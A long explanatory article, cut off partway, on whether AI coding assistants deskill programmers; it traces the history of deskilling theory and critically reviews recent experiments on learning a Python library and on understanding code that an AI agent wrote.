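# Deskilling of software developers by AI coding assistants

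## What deskilling means for programmers

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person had, or the failure to gain one that the person would otherwise have gained, because a tool does the work. The question has become a live one for software developers because AI tools now produce a large share of the code that developers used to type themselves. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey by a company that sells programming tools, more than 15,000 professional developers described the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average they reported that AI agents had written about 47% of it outright, that they had written about 38% with some AI assistance, and that about 27% was theirs alone. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked from ranges. They are also self-reports.)

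Other counts differ widely from these. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). But *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 widely used open-source repositories, found declared AI involvement in only 5.32% of July's commits (saved batches of changes), up from 0.48% in August 2025. The open-source count includes only AI use that programmers disclose, so the actual share is at least that high.

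None of these figures measures skill. A developer can hand over most of the typing without losing skill, but can also hand over a small part of the work and miss what they would have learned by doing it.

### Where the idea comes from

Worry about deskilling is older than AI. The political economist Harry Braverman set off the modern debate with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that managers break skilled work into simple pieces so that they can pay less for it and control it more closely. Three years later the sociologist Philip Kraft made a similar case about programming in *Programmers and Managers*. His main example was structured programming, the discipline of building programs from a few standard control structures. Most programmers regarded it as an improvement in their craft, but Kraft saw it as management's main tool for replacing expensive programmers with cheaper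 ones.

In *A book review* (1978), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed Kraft's deskilling thesis as almost entirely without evidence. He argued, as people still do, that machines take over the routine, clerical part of programming and leave the non-routine part, while society asks for more ambitious software, so the profession ends up needing more intellectual sophistication. His prediction proved mostly correct. About three decades later, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM, judged that most of Kraft's predictions had failed, chiefly because software kept getting more complex and its maintenance never became the routine, easily managed work Kraft expected.

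But Kraft and Dijkstra were arguing about jobs and how much skill employers would need to pay for. A programmer's own ability is a separate matter, because a job can demand more skill while giving the person in it less practice.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the usual starting point for understanding how automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about the operators who stay in an automated plant to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. Their skill fades because they no longer work the controls, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Reliability makes this worse, since operators of a plant that almost never fails get almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need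 the greatest investment in operator training. Airlines have the same difficulty with pilots' manual flying skills.

The analogy with software is good but imperfect. Bainbridge's operators often had seconds or minutes to act, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers without that pressure. A programmer checking a proposed change can usually stop and read it, though less often during an outage.

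### Three outcomes that look alike

Bainbridge kept apart three things that the debate about programmers tends to run together.

In skill decay, people who were once competent at something get worse at it because they stop doing it. The best estimates of how fast this happens come from outside programming. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 457 reports, estimated that people lose half of what training added to their accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half of what it added to their speed after about thirteen months. But all the skills it covered had a physical component, and programming is mostly thinking, so these figures are not a reliable guide to when a programmer will forget how to debug.

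Failure to acquire skill affects learners, who never become competent. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. A recent medical term for this is "never-skilling". According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced it alongside "mis-skilling", which means learning the tool's errors as if they were knowledge. Medical writers often use "deskilling" only for the decay of existing skills, so two people who disagree about whether AI "deskills" may only be using the word differently.

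Poor comprehension of one's own code is a separate problem from lack of skill. Code comprehension means knowing what a given piece of code contains and how it behaves. Bainbridge described a similar kind of knowledge in manual plant operators, who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over without that preparation lacks a current picture of the plant, however skilled they are. Similarly, an excellent programmer may know very little about a module that an AI tool wrote yesterday.

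Programmers can be slow to fix the same bug for different reasons that are not visible from the outside. Suppose a payment system fails at night and three engineers struggle to repair it. The first used to trace such faults easily but has not done it for two years, and needs refresher work. The second has never traced one without help and needs to be taught how. The third knows how to trace faults but has never read this part of the program, and needs an afternoon with the code. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others, though much commentary treats it as if it were.

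### What each kind of tool leaves to the programmer

How much practice a programmer loses depends on what the tool takes over, and each generation of tools has taken over more. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted development, traces this progression.

Autocomplete suggests the next words or lines as the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, which appeared as a preview in June 2021, is the standard example. The programmer still decides how to divide up the problem and where each piece goes, and has to look at each suggestion at least briefly before accepting it.

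A chat assistant answers questions in ordinary language and supplies code. The programmer must still copy or adapt that code to fit the program, run it and work out why anything breaks, though they can paste error messages back into the chat. From 2023 on, editors such as Cursor reduced this work by letting the AI propose changes directly in the files for the programmer to review.

Coding agents, such as the well-known Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files and run commands themselves. Given a task, an agent reads the existing code, writes the changes, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail, stopping when the task is complete or when it needs a human. The programmer's part shrinks to giving instructions and reviewing the result. There is also more to review. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found that commits made with agents are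 larger than those people write alone.

Programmers can use AI-written code without reviewing it. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing what one wants and running the result without reading the code. Michels and colleagues cite a developer who described running about a hundred agents at once on a single program without stopping to read what they wrote.

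The move from chat assistants to agents probably matters most for programmers' skills. A programmer using a chat assistant at least sees the program fail, whereas an agent can diagnose and fix the failure before the programmer knows about it. About a quarter of the senior developers in the JetBrains survey, who have the most skill to lose, generated over 80% of their code with agents. That fraction was smaller among juniors, who leaned more towards writing code with assistance.

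### Offloading, practice and errors

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives counting on one's fingers and writing a note as everyday examples. Offloading usually helps with the task at hand, and any harm it does comes later.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured how offloading affects both performance on a task and later memory of it. Their participants copied arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at each look, or offload by looking back repeatedly. For half of the 172 people in the first experiment, the researchers added a two-second wait before the original reappeared. Those people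 looked back less and memorised more than the others. They did worse at the copying but better on a surprise memory test afterwards.

A second experiment found that offloading still hurt memory when people knew the test was coming. In the third, however, researchers forced participants to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test showed almost no harm to their memory. The goal of learning seems to have offset most of the effect of offloading.

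Remembering pictures is very different from writing software, but the result fits a distinction that recurs in the debate about programmers, between delegation and deliberate use. Programmers who delegate have the AI produce the solution and accept it with little effort to understand it. Those who use AI deliberately still do the thinking, for example by asking for explanations or resolving errors themselves. If intention matters as much as Grinschgl and colleagues' third experiment suggests, two programmers with the same tool could learn very different amounts.

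Research on memory partly explains why doing the work oneself can teach things that reading a correct answer does not. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone but often make the knowledge last longer. *Learning Through Retrieval Variability* lists several, including spacing out study sessions, mixing different materials, and recalling an answer rather than rereading it. In the experiment in *Can we learn from errors?*, people who tried to recall something and then received a correction learned more than people who restudied it, even when their attempt had been wrong. Without the correction, trying to recall produced more false memories than restudying did.

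Debugging lets programmers attempt a fix and learn quickly whether it was right. They guess at the cause of an error, change something, run the program, and see the result within seconds. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* makes this argument about a 2026 trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which participants without an AI assistant ran into errors and had to resolve them, while those with one largely did not.

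Difficulty does not always help people learn, though. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* argues that the benefit depends on how much the learner must hold in mind at once. A beginner reading unfamiliar code must hold a great deal, and may well learn less from staring at an error for an hour than from getting a clear explanation after ten minutes. Most of the underlying experiments used materials such as vocabulary and sentences, so applying their results to programming is a plausible inference that only experiments on programmers can settle.

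### Why the test has to be unaided

The quality of work done with AI does not show how much of it the person could have done alone. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, said in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* that people can perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Only a test taken without AI can distinguish those borrowed skills from the person's own.

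Performance with an AI tool and performance without it can move in opposite directions. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* summarises a field experiment in high school mathematics in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised students' results during practice but lowered them when the students later worked alone. The practice scores alone would not have revealed this harm, which a version of the tutor with guardrails designed for learning largely avoided.

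Measuring deskilling requires testing people without the AI and comparing their scores with a baseline. For skill decay, the baseline is the same people's earlier performance, or that of similar people who kept practising. Scientific American describes a study of Polish endoscopists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before an AI detection system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so something besides the AI may have changed. Failure to acquire skill has to be measured against beginners who learned without the tool, because beginners start near zero and nearly any training looks like progress in a before-and-after comparison.

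Questions about a program someone has just produced measure how well they understand that code, or what they learned from that one task. Testing their general skill requires giving them a new problem.

Researchers usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size, written *d* or *g*: the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Say that 80 programmers take a debugging test without AI. The 40 who trained by hand average 70 points out of 100, the 40 who trained with an assistant average 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then

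*d* = (70 − 60) / 20 = 0.5.

With a standard deviation of 10, the same ten points would give *d* = 1.0, because the gap would be large compared with the ordinary differences between people. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. (*g* is *d* with a slight correction for small samples; here it would change the result by about 1%.)

A medium effect (*d* = 0.5) leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average hand-trained programmer beats about 69% of the assistant-trained group, and a randomly chosen hand-trained programmer outscores a randomly chosen assistant-trained one about 64% of the time. For comparison, the accuracy loss in *Procedural skill retention and decay* grew by 0.08 standard deviations per month of disuse, or roughly half a standard deviation in six months.

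An effect size is also an estimate. With 40 people in each group, a measured *d* of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.05 to 0.95, which is from almost no effect to a very large one.

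## The Anthropic trial: learning a new library with an AI assistant

In January 2026, two researchers working with Anthropic published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment that both sides of the deskilling debate have argued over since. They had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant did clearly worse.

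The participants started with no knowledge of the library, so the trial is evidence about failing to learn a skill rather than losing one.

### The tasks and the quiz

The library was Trio, which Python programmers use for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts several jobs and switches between them while some are waiting, for example for a reply from a server. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because it is less well known than asyncio, Python's standard library for asynchronous programming, and because using it requires understanding new concepts as well as fluency in Python. One such concept is the "nursery", a block of code that starts several jobs and does not end until all of them have finished.

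The researchers recruited through a crowd-work platform and paid a flat $150. Participants had to have more than a year of Python experience, write Python at least weekly, and have tried AI coding assistants at least a few times. Anthropic's summary, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), describes them as "mostly junior", and the trade press repeated this. They were beginners at Trio, but 29 of the 52 reported seven or more years of coding experience, and only four reported three years or less.

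After a warm-up exercise without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone got starter code, instructions and a short explanation of the relevant concepts, and could search the web. The 26 people in the AI group also had a chat assistant beside the code editor. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to the participant's code, and could produce a complete, correct solution to both tasks on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and to expect a quiz afterward.

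The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points and covered seven concepts from the tasks. Participants had to find faults in some pieces of code, work out what others would do, and answer questions about principles, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails with an unhandled error. They did not have to write code and could not look back at their own solutions.

### What went wrong in the pilots

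Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots with a total of 186 people, more than three times as many as in the trial. In a pilot with 39 people, 35% of the control group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway. The researchers made the ban more explicit for the next 107 people, but about a quarter of the control group still broke it. Some participants also used AI on the quiz. The platform they were using did not allow screen recording, so the researchers moved to one that did and checked the recordings for AI use.

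The same failures could easily cause a remote experiment to miss a real effect if it relies on participants' word that they aren't using AI. When people in the control group secretly use it, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference shrinks. The test also no longer measures what they can do unaided if they use AI while taking it.

In the third pilot, with 20 people, participants scrolled between quiz questions and worked out some answers from code in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, because AI users were completing more tasks and so encountering more of the concepts.

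In the last pilot, also with 20 people, only 60% of the control group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Recordings showed people without AI getting stuck on basic Python unrelated to Trio, such as how to format a string, so the researchers added hints on those points for the main trial. The quiz gap in this pilot was very large (*d* = 1.7), but small pilots often exaggerate effects, so they planned the main trial around an effect half that size.

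### The result

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic reports that the control group averaged 67%, though that figure is probably a little too high, for reasons given below. The effect size was *d* = 0.738, close to what is conventionally called large, with *p* = 0.010. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance in about one in a hundred such trials. Adjusting for how quickly people did the warm-up barely changed the effect size (*d* = 0.725).

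If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.738 means that the average person in the control group scored higher than about 77% of the AI group. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.30, so the true effect could be small or very large.

The control group scored higher at every level of coding experience. One critical blog post, *Opinionated Read*, argues from the same breakdown that programmers with one to three years' experience became much faster with AI without scoring significantly lower on the quiz. But that category contained only four people, two in each group, too few to support any conclusion.

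The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. The researchers had not committed to this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. The pattern makes sense, though, because both groups had read plenty of Trio code by the time of the quiz, but the control group had done more of the debugging.

AI users finished in about 23 minutes on average and the control group in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.391). This surprised the researchers because the assistant could have written all the code, but the recordings showed that many participants did not ask it to. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions, and at least one spent six minutes on a single question. The comparison probably understates the time saved slightly, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task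 and nobody in the AI group did.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, gives another reason for the small time saving. Half of the AI group retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Excluding them, he calculates, AI users were about 25% faster, so the trial does not prove that AI fails to speed programmers up. Those who retyped code did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it, so retyping seems to have taught them nothing extra.

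### Fifteen points or seventeen

Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group scored 17% lower, and most coverage repeats this number. They also report that the averages differed by 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, and

4.15 / 27 = 15.4%.

Shen and Tamkin posted a revised version on 1 February 2026, but it did not resolve the discrepancy. Their note on the changes lists only corrected typos in the table of participants' backgrounds and a corrected link to the study plan.

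The text of Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The description of its chart gives them as about 50% and about 65%, a gap that fits the 4.15 points almost exactly. Most likely, the 67% is slightly wrong, the 17% follows from it, and the real gap was about 15 percentage points.

"17% lower" is also misleading because the difference is in percentage points. The AI group's average score was about a quarter lower than the control group's, whichever pair of figures is right. None of this affects the conclusion that the control group did better.

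### Errors as lessons

Shen and Tamkin argue that people without AI learned more because they had to fix their own errors. The median participant without AI encountered three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median AI user. Of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error, ten were in the AI group.

Most of the errors were trivial, such as a mistyped variable name. The valuable ones came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, if a programmer wants a function to pause for a second but writes `trio.sleep(1)` without `await`, Python creates the pause but never carries it out. The program continues without pausing, and a warning appears that something "was never awaited". To fix the error, the programmer has to find out that calling an asynchronous function only prepares the work, and that `await` runs it. The quiz tested this idea, but someone who pastes in a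 correct solution never sees the warning that leads to it.

This account fits the wide gap on debugging questions, but the trial did not test it directly, because the researchers did not vary how many errors people met. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a blog post sceptical of the whole study, reasonably objects that the AI users who spent longest going back and forth with the assistant over faulty code got the lowest scores. If time and exposure to errors were enough, they should have done well. The obvious reply is that these people had the assistant resolve the errors for them. So if the account is right, working out the cause of an error oneself helps, but merely seeing more errors does little.

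People in the control group rated their own learning higher than the AI group did, although both groups enjoyed the tasks. One AI user wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy", and said they had read the introduction to Trio less closely than usual. Several others wished they had paid more attention.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Results varied very widely within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns based on what they asked, how often they asked, and how much time they spent actively coding.

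| Pattern | People | Average time | Average score | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% | Had the assistant write all the code |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | 22 min | 35% | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding |
| AI debugging | 4 | 31 min | 24% | Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check their code |
| Generation then comprehension | 2 | 24 min | 86% | Had code written, then asked questions about it |
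| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% | Asked for code and an explanation together |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | 22 min | 65% | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves |

The table covers 24 of the 26 AI users. One of the other two had no screen recording, and the researchers do not explain why the other is missing.

Weighting each pattern by its number of people, the three with high scores average

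(2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65) / 12 ≈ 69%,

and the three with low scores average

(4 × 39 + 4 × 35 + 4 × 24) / 12 ≈ 33%.

Twelve AI users did about as well as the control group, and twelve did about half as well. The high scorers took about 23 minutes on average and the low scorers about 24. Only the people who fully delegated the task saved much time, and those who kept asking the assistant to debug were so slow that they raised the low scorers' average.

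This became the most quoted part of the study, probably because it suggests that deliberate use doesn't harm learning and that delegation causes all the harm. The clearest example is the contrast between the patterns called "delegation" and "generation then comprehension". People in both groups began by having the assistant write the code. The only visible difference is that the second group then asked questions about it, and they scored 86%, compared with 39% for the delegation group.

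But the 86% comes from two people. If one of them had scored 30 points lower, the average would have been 71%. Even the largest group has only seven members, and its average could easily be off by 15 points in either direction. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* speculates that asking for an explanation after seeing the code works better than asking for both at once, because the reader then knows what to ask about. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it here is a comparison of two people with three, as the post more or less admits.

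The patterns are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Seven people count as having asked only about concepts, but in a separate tally only four AI users wrote most of their code without copying or pasting any from the assistant. At least three of the seven must therefore have taken some code from its answers, perhaps from examples in its explanations.

### Why the patterns do not show what causes learning

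Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant, but participants chose how to use it. The difference between the AI group and the control group is therefore good evidence of cause and effect, but the differences among the six patterns of use are not. Anthropic acknowledges this, although the advice to managers and programmers in its summary relies heavily on the patterns.

People who ask good conceptual questions may differ from people who delegate in ways that would have affected their scores anyway. Eighteen of the 26 AI users had worked with asyncio before. Someone who already knows what `await` does can ask how Trio differs from asyncio and write the rest alone, while someone new to the idea may not know what to ask and, with limited time, may ask for a finished answer. The first would probably score higher on the quiz even if neither had used an assistant. The researchers tested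 everyone's knowledge of asynchronous programming beforehand, but they do not report those scores by usage pattern.

The gap of about 37 percentage points between the high-scoring and low-scoring patterns is large enough to be a reason for caution. The published effect size implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If scores with that spread followed a bell curve, dividing people into a top half and a bottom half by score alone would produce a gap of about 33 points. That figure would be somewhat higher for AI users, whose scores varied more than the control group's. Sorting people by how they used the assistant thus separated strong scores from weak ones about as completely as sorting them by the scores themselves. Behaviour might really predict learning that well, but a split this clean could also come from drawing the lines between patterns with the results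 in view. Shen and Tamkin do not say whether they knew the scores when they drew those lines, though they certainly used the scores to decide which patterns to call high and low.

The comparison with the control group has a related flaw. It sets half of the AI group, selected for its high scores and averaging 69%, against the whole control group, which averaged about 65%. If, in the extreme case, the deliberate users were simply the strongest half of the AI group, the fair comparison would be with the strongest half of the control group, which would have averaged somewhere around 80%. Even deliberate use would then have lowered scores by about ten points. If the deliberate users were instead ordinary programmers who worked in a better way, it would not have lowered scores at all, and the trial cannot distinguish these cases.

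Other trials make chance a less likely explanation. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compares Shen and Tamkin's results with those of several experiments that also randomly assigned access to AI and then observed how people used it. In trials with a total of 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that assistance lowered later unaided performance (*d* of about −0.42), mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect among 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

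The same pattern is unlikely to have recurred across these trials by chance. But as Fan points out, participants in all of them chose how to use the tool, so stronger or more motivated learners may have chosen explanations each time. Repeating the same design cannot rule this out. Researchers would need to assign participants a way of using AI, as some experiments with students have done.

The difference between Contractor and Reyes's result and the Anthropic one also suggests that access to AI has no single effect. If the effect depends on how people use the tool, the average depends on how many of them delegate. Half of Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell into the low-scoring patterns. A group with a larger share of such users would presumably have shown a larger loss, and a group with a smaller share might have shown none.

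### Whether the quiz measured coding skill

Many programmers objected that remembering a library's details is not what makes someone good at the job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a trade press report, quotes a version of this objection from the writer Tom Smykowski, who said the trial shows how AI affects "learning things that are new to you" and not how it affects programmers in general.

Shen and Tamkin had participants learn a new library because programmers have to do this throughout their careers. They used a short tutorial and practice task because companies often introduce new staff to internal tools that way. The questions tested debugging, code reading and concepts because someone who supervises AI-written code has to notice when it is wrong, follow what it does, and judge whether it uses a library as intended. They left out code writing because syntax errors are easy to fix with a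 search and would have made the scores harder to interpret.

That is a good defence of the questions, but not of the word "skill" in the title. Knowing how Trio handles a failed task is knowledge of one library, and a programmer can lack it and still be excellent at debugging. The quiz included new pieces of code, so it tested more than whether people remembered their own solutions, but nobody had to debug a program of any size or solve a new problem with Trio. The trial established that people who used the assistant came away knowing less about the library they had just used. If the same happens with every new tool, they could become weaker programmers, but that is an extrapolation from one hour's work.

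Goedecke suggests that a programmer who learns only 75% as much from each task could still learn as much overall by doing more tasks. In his example, the programmer would need to do a third more tasks to break even (1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33). AI users in the trial fell short of that, working about 9% faster but scoring about a quarter lower on the quiz. Full delegators could have done about 28% more tasks than the control group, but their average quiz score was only 60% as high. If quiz scores are used as a crude measure of learning, they would have needed to work about 1.7 times as fast as the control group to break even. The chat assistant did not make anyone in the trial that fast. A coding agent might, but the programmer would also do less of each task and presumably learn less from it.

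The timing of the quiz is a more serious weakness. Participants took it straight after the tasks, and *Opinionated Read* raises the question of what would have happened a day or a week later. The gap might have widened, as research on desirable difficulties suggests. It might equally have vanished, because people who never use Trio again will forget it however they learned it, and people who use it daily will pick up what they missed. Anthropic concedes that the study leaves this open.

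The pressure to hurry may have exaggerated the effect. Participants earned the same fee however much they learned and had no reason to care about Trio afterward. One AI user wrote that the time limit had changed how they usually worked and left less time to build a mental picture of the library. Some of the delegators might have slowed down and read the code if they had to maintain it as part of a job. But many programmers also work to deadlines, and they get less warning of a production failure than the participants had of the test.

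*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the control group was at an unfair disadvantage. The coding platform apparently lacked code completion, which fills in names and syntax as a programmer types, so only the AI users had help with syntax. The review concludes that the trial compared tools with no tools and that its result therefore does not hold. This objection is strong against the comparison of times but weaker against the quiz scores, because a handicap should have lowered the control group's scores, and that group scored higher. The lack of code completion could still have affected the quiz result if working without it taught people more than they would have learned in their normal editor. The quiz gap was larger in the last pilot, where the control group struggled most, but with 20 people that may be noise.

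The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already old at the time. Goedecke wonders why a study funded by Anthropic did not use one of Anthropic's own models, which were much better. A stronger model would probably have changed little for people who delegated, since GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, but it might have given clearer explanations to people who asked questions and raised their scores. Whether the tool is a chat assistant or a coding agent probably matters more than which model it runs on. Shen and Tamkin suspect that composing questions for the chat assistant helped some people learn. They did not test a coding agent, but they expect agents, which require less question-writing, to harm learning more than the chat assistant did.

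## Two experiments on whether programmers understand code that AI wrote

Six months after the Anthropic trial, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave a coding agent to half of a group of 54 computer science students. They asked a narrower question than Shen and Tamkin had, which was whether people understand the program they have just handed in, regardless of what they learned for the next one.

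According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey tested people on code they had produced themselves. Researchers had little reason to test this when writing a program more or less guaranteed that the programmer knew what was in it.

### Building a game with an agent or by hand

The students built a web game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The game has three files, with HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript to run the game. Everyone had starter files, a list of requirements and up to 50 minutes.

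The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The coding agent edited the student's files, showed its changes for the student to accept or reject, and summarised what it had done. The chatbot could not see the files. It answered syntax questions with generic examples a few lines long and refused to write or debug the game.

Balepur and colleagues preferred this restricted chatbot to a ban on AI because bans are hard to enforce, as Shen and Tamkin had found in their pilots. But this means the experiment compares an agent with something close to writing code by hand. An ordinary chat assistant like the one in the Anthropic trial would have written the whole game on request, and its users might have understood no more than the agent users did.

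The participants were students who averaged 5.4 years of coding experience, and most were working towards a master's degree or a doctorate. The two groups did about equally well on a preliminary quiz about web programming. The agent group then finished the game faster and met more of the 15 rules on the researchers' hidden checklist.

### Questions about one's own code

Every student's program was different, so the researchers had a language model tailor the questions to each submission as it came in. Each student got up to 12 questions, three of each kind, and while answering could see only the snippets of the program included in the questions.

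In one kind of question, students had to pick out the names of functions and page elements in their program from a list that included invented ones. In another, they saw two snippets that did the same job in slightly different ways and had to say which was theirs. They also had to say what a snippet was for, and what would happen if part of it changed. For example, they saw a line of HTML labelled `status` and had to say what would happen if the label became `game-status` and everything else stayed the same. The JavaScript would still look for the old label, so the message announcing whose turn it was would never update.

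| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the four kinds, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The overall effect was large (*d* above 0.80).

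The gap was by far the widest on questions that asked programmers to recognise their own code. Agent users scored 59%, where guessing between two snippets would give 50%. I don't think these questions test understanding much, since a programmer can know exactly what a function does without remembering whether it goes through the board row by row or square by square. Without them, the overall gap shrinks from about 17 points to about 11.

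The results on the questions about purpose are harder to dismiss, because agent users had the snippet on the screen and still got its purpose wrong more than a third of the time.

Yet both groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, probably the closest of these tasks to everyday maintenance. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The questions cannot have been very easy, because both groups got about a quarter of them wrong. With only 27 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 15 points.

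Program length may explain some of the gap. The JavaScript files averaged 125 lines in the agent group and 83 in the chatbot group, probably because agent users had completed more of the game. Longer programs are harder to remember, and agent users with shorter files did better on the questions. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how complete each game was, but they do not report a similar check for length.

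### Extending the program without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game: a win for holding all four corners, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone now had the restricted chatbot. If understanding the code matters in practice, the agent group should have struggled.

After adjusting for the preliminary quiz, the researchers estimated that agent users met about 4 percentage points more of the checklist for this task. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the difference is not statistically significant.

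Balepur and colleagues think that two opposite effects cancelled out. Agent users started with better programs, which helped them, but understood those programs less well, which held them back. A statistical model splits the agent's total effect on the extension score (where 1 is a perfect score) into three parts:

0.177 (better starting program) − 0.204 (poorer comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038.

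Holding the quality of the starting program constant removes the first part:

−0.204 + 0.065 = −0.139.

The model implies that an agent user would have scored about 14 points lower than a chatbot user who started with an equally good program, which is why the agent group's small advantage reverses.

The marking scheme explains the head start. Six of the 12 rules for the extension count as broken if the program has no logic for taking turns or for detecting a win. A student whose first game lacked that logic had to build it before earning those points for the new features.

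The reversal, however, is weaker evidence than the comprehension scores. Nearly all agent users submitted a good first program regardless of ability, while chatbot users had to write one mostly by themselves. Matching people on the quality of that program therefore compares ordinary agent users with some of the strongest chatbot users, and a 12-question quiz can only partly correct for this difference in ability. The estimated effect of poor comprehension has a similar problem, because better programmers are probably better at both understanding their code and extending it.

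Comparing the randomly assigned groups directly avoids these problems, and that comparison showed no clear difference. It may have slightly disadvantaged the agent users, because the chatbot group had already worked with the chatbot during the first task, while the agent group had a five-minute warm-up.

### Pasted prompts and accepted edits

Nearly 80% of the agent users' prompts were requirements copied from the task description, and 25 of the 27 students submitted such a prompt at least once. Those 25 averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students sometimes wrote more technical prompts, naming the page element or function they wanted the agent to change, and they averaged 74%.

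The students also differed in how they reviewed the agent's edits. Six sent a new prompt at least once without reviewing the previous changes, which were then accepted automatically. These six averaged about 62% on comprehension. The seven who at some point accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's 84%.

These groups are small and overlapping, and people chose their own habits, so the same caution applies as with the six patterns in the Anthropic trial. The file-by-file reviewers had scored 71% on the preliminary quiz, compared with 60% for those who accepted changes automatically. Automatic acceptance was still associated with lower comprehension after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but they call this part of their analysis exploratory. Their model of prompting habits is also hard to take literally, because its coefficients give a comprehension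 score of about 110% for a student of average background who wrote only technical prompts.

The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, slightly below those who pasted requirements, even though the six had done marginally better on the preliminary quiz. In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, people who asked for explanations were among the high scorers. Timing may explain the difference. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a request to explain the whole project first, which would mostly have covered the starter files and not the code that the agent was about to write. But explanation requests made up less than 5% of all prompts, so the result could easily be noise.

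Prior skill predicted comprehension with both tools, but it predicted the quality of the first game only in the chatbot group, because agent users of all abilities did well. A teacher or employer would have had trouble telling from the finished games alone which agent users were the stronger programmers.

### Why students still preferred the agent

The agent users knew they understood less than the chatbot users did. They rated their own understanding lower, and across both groups people's ratings were a reasonable guide to their actual scores.

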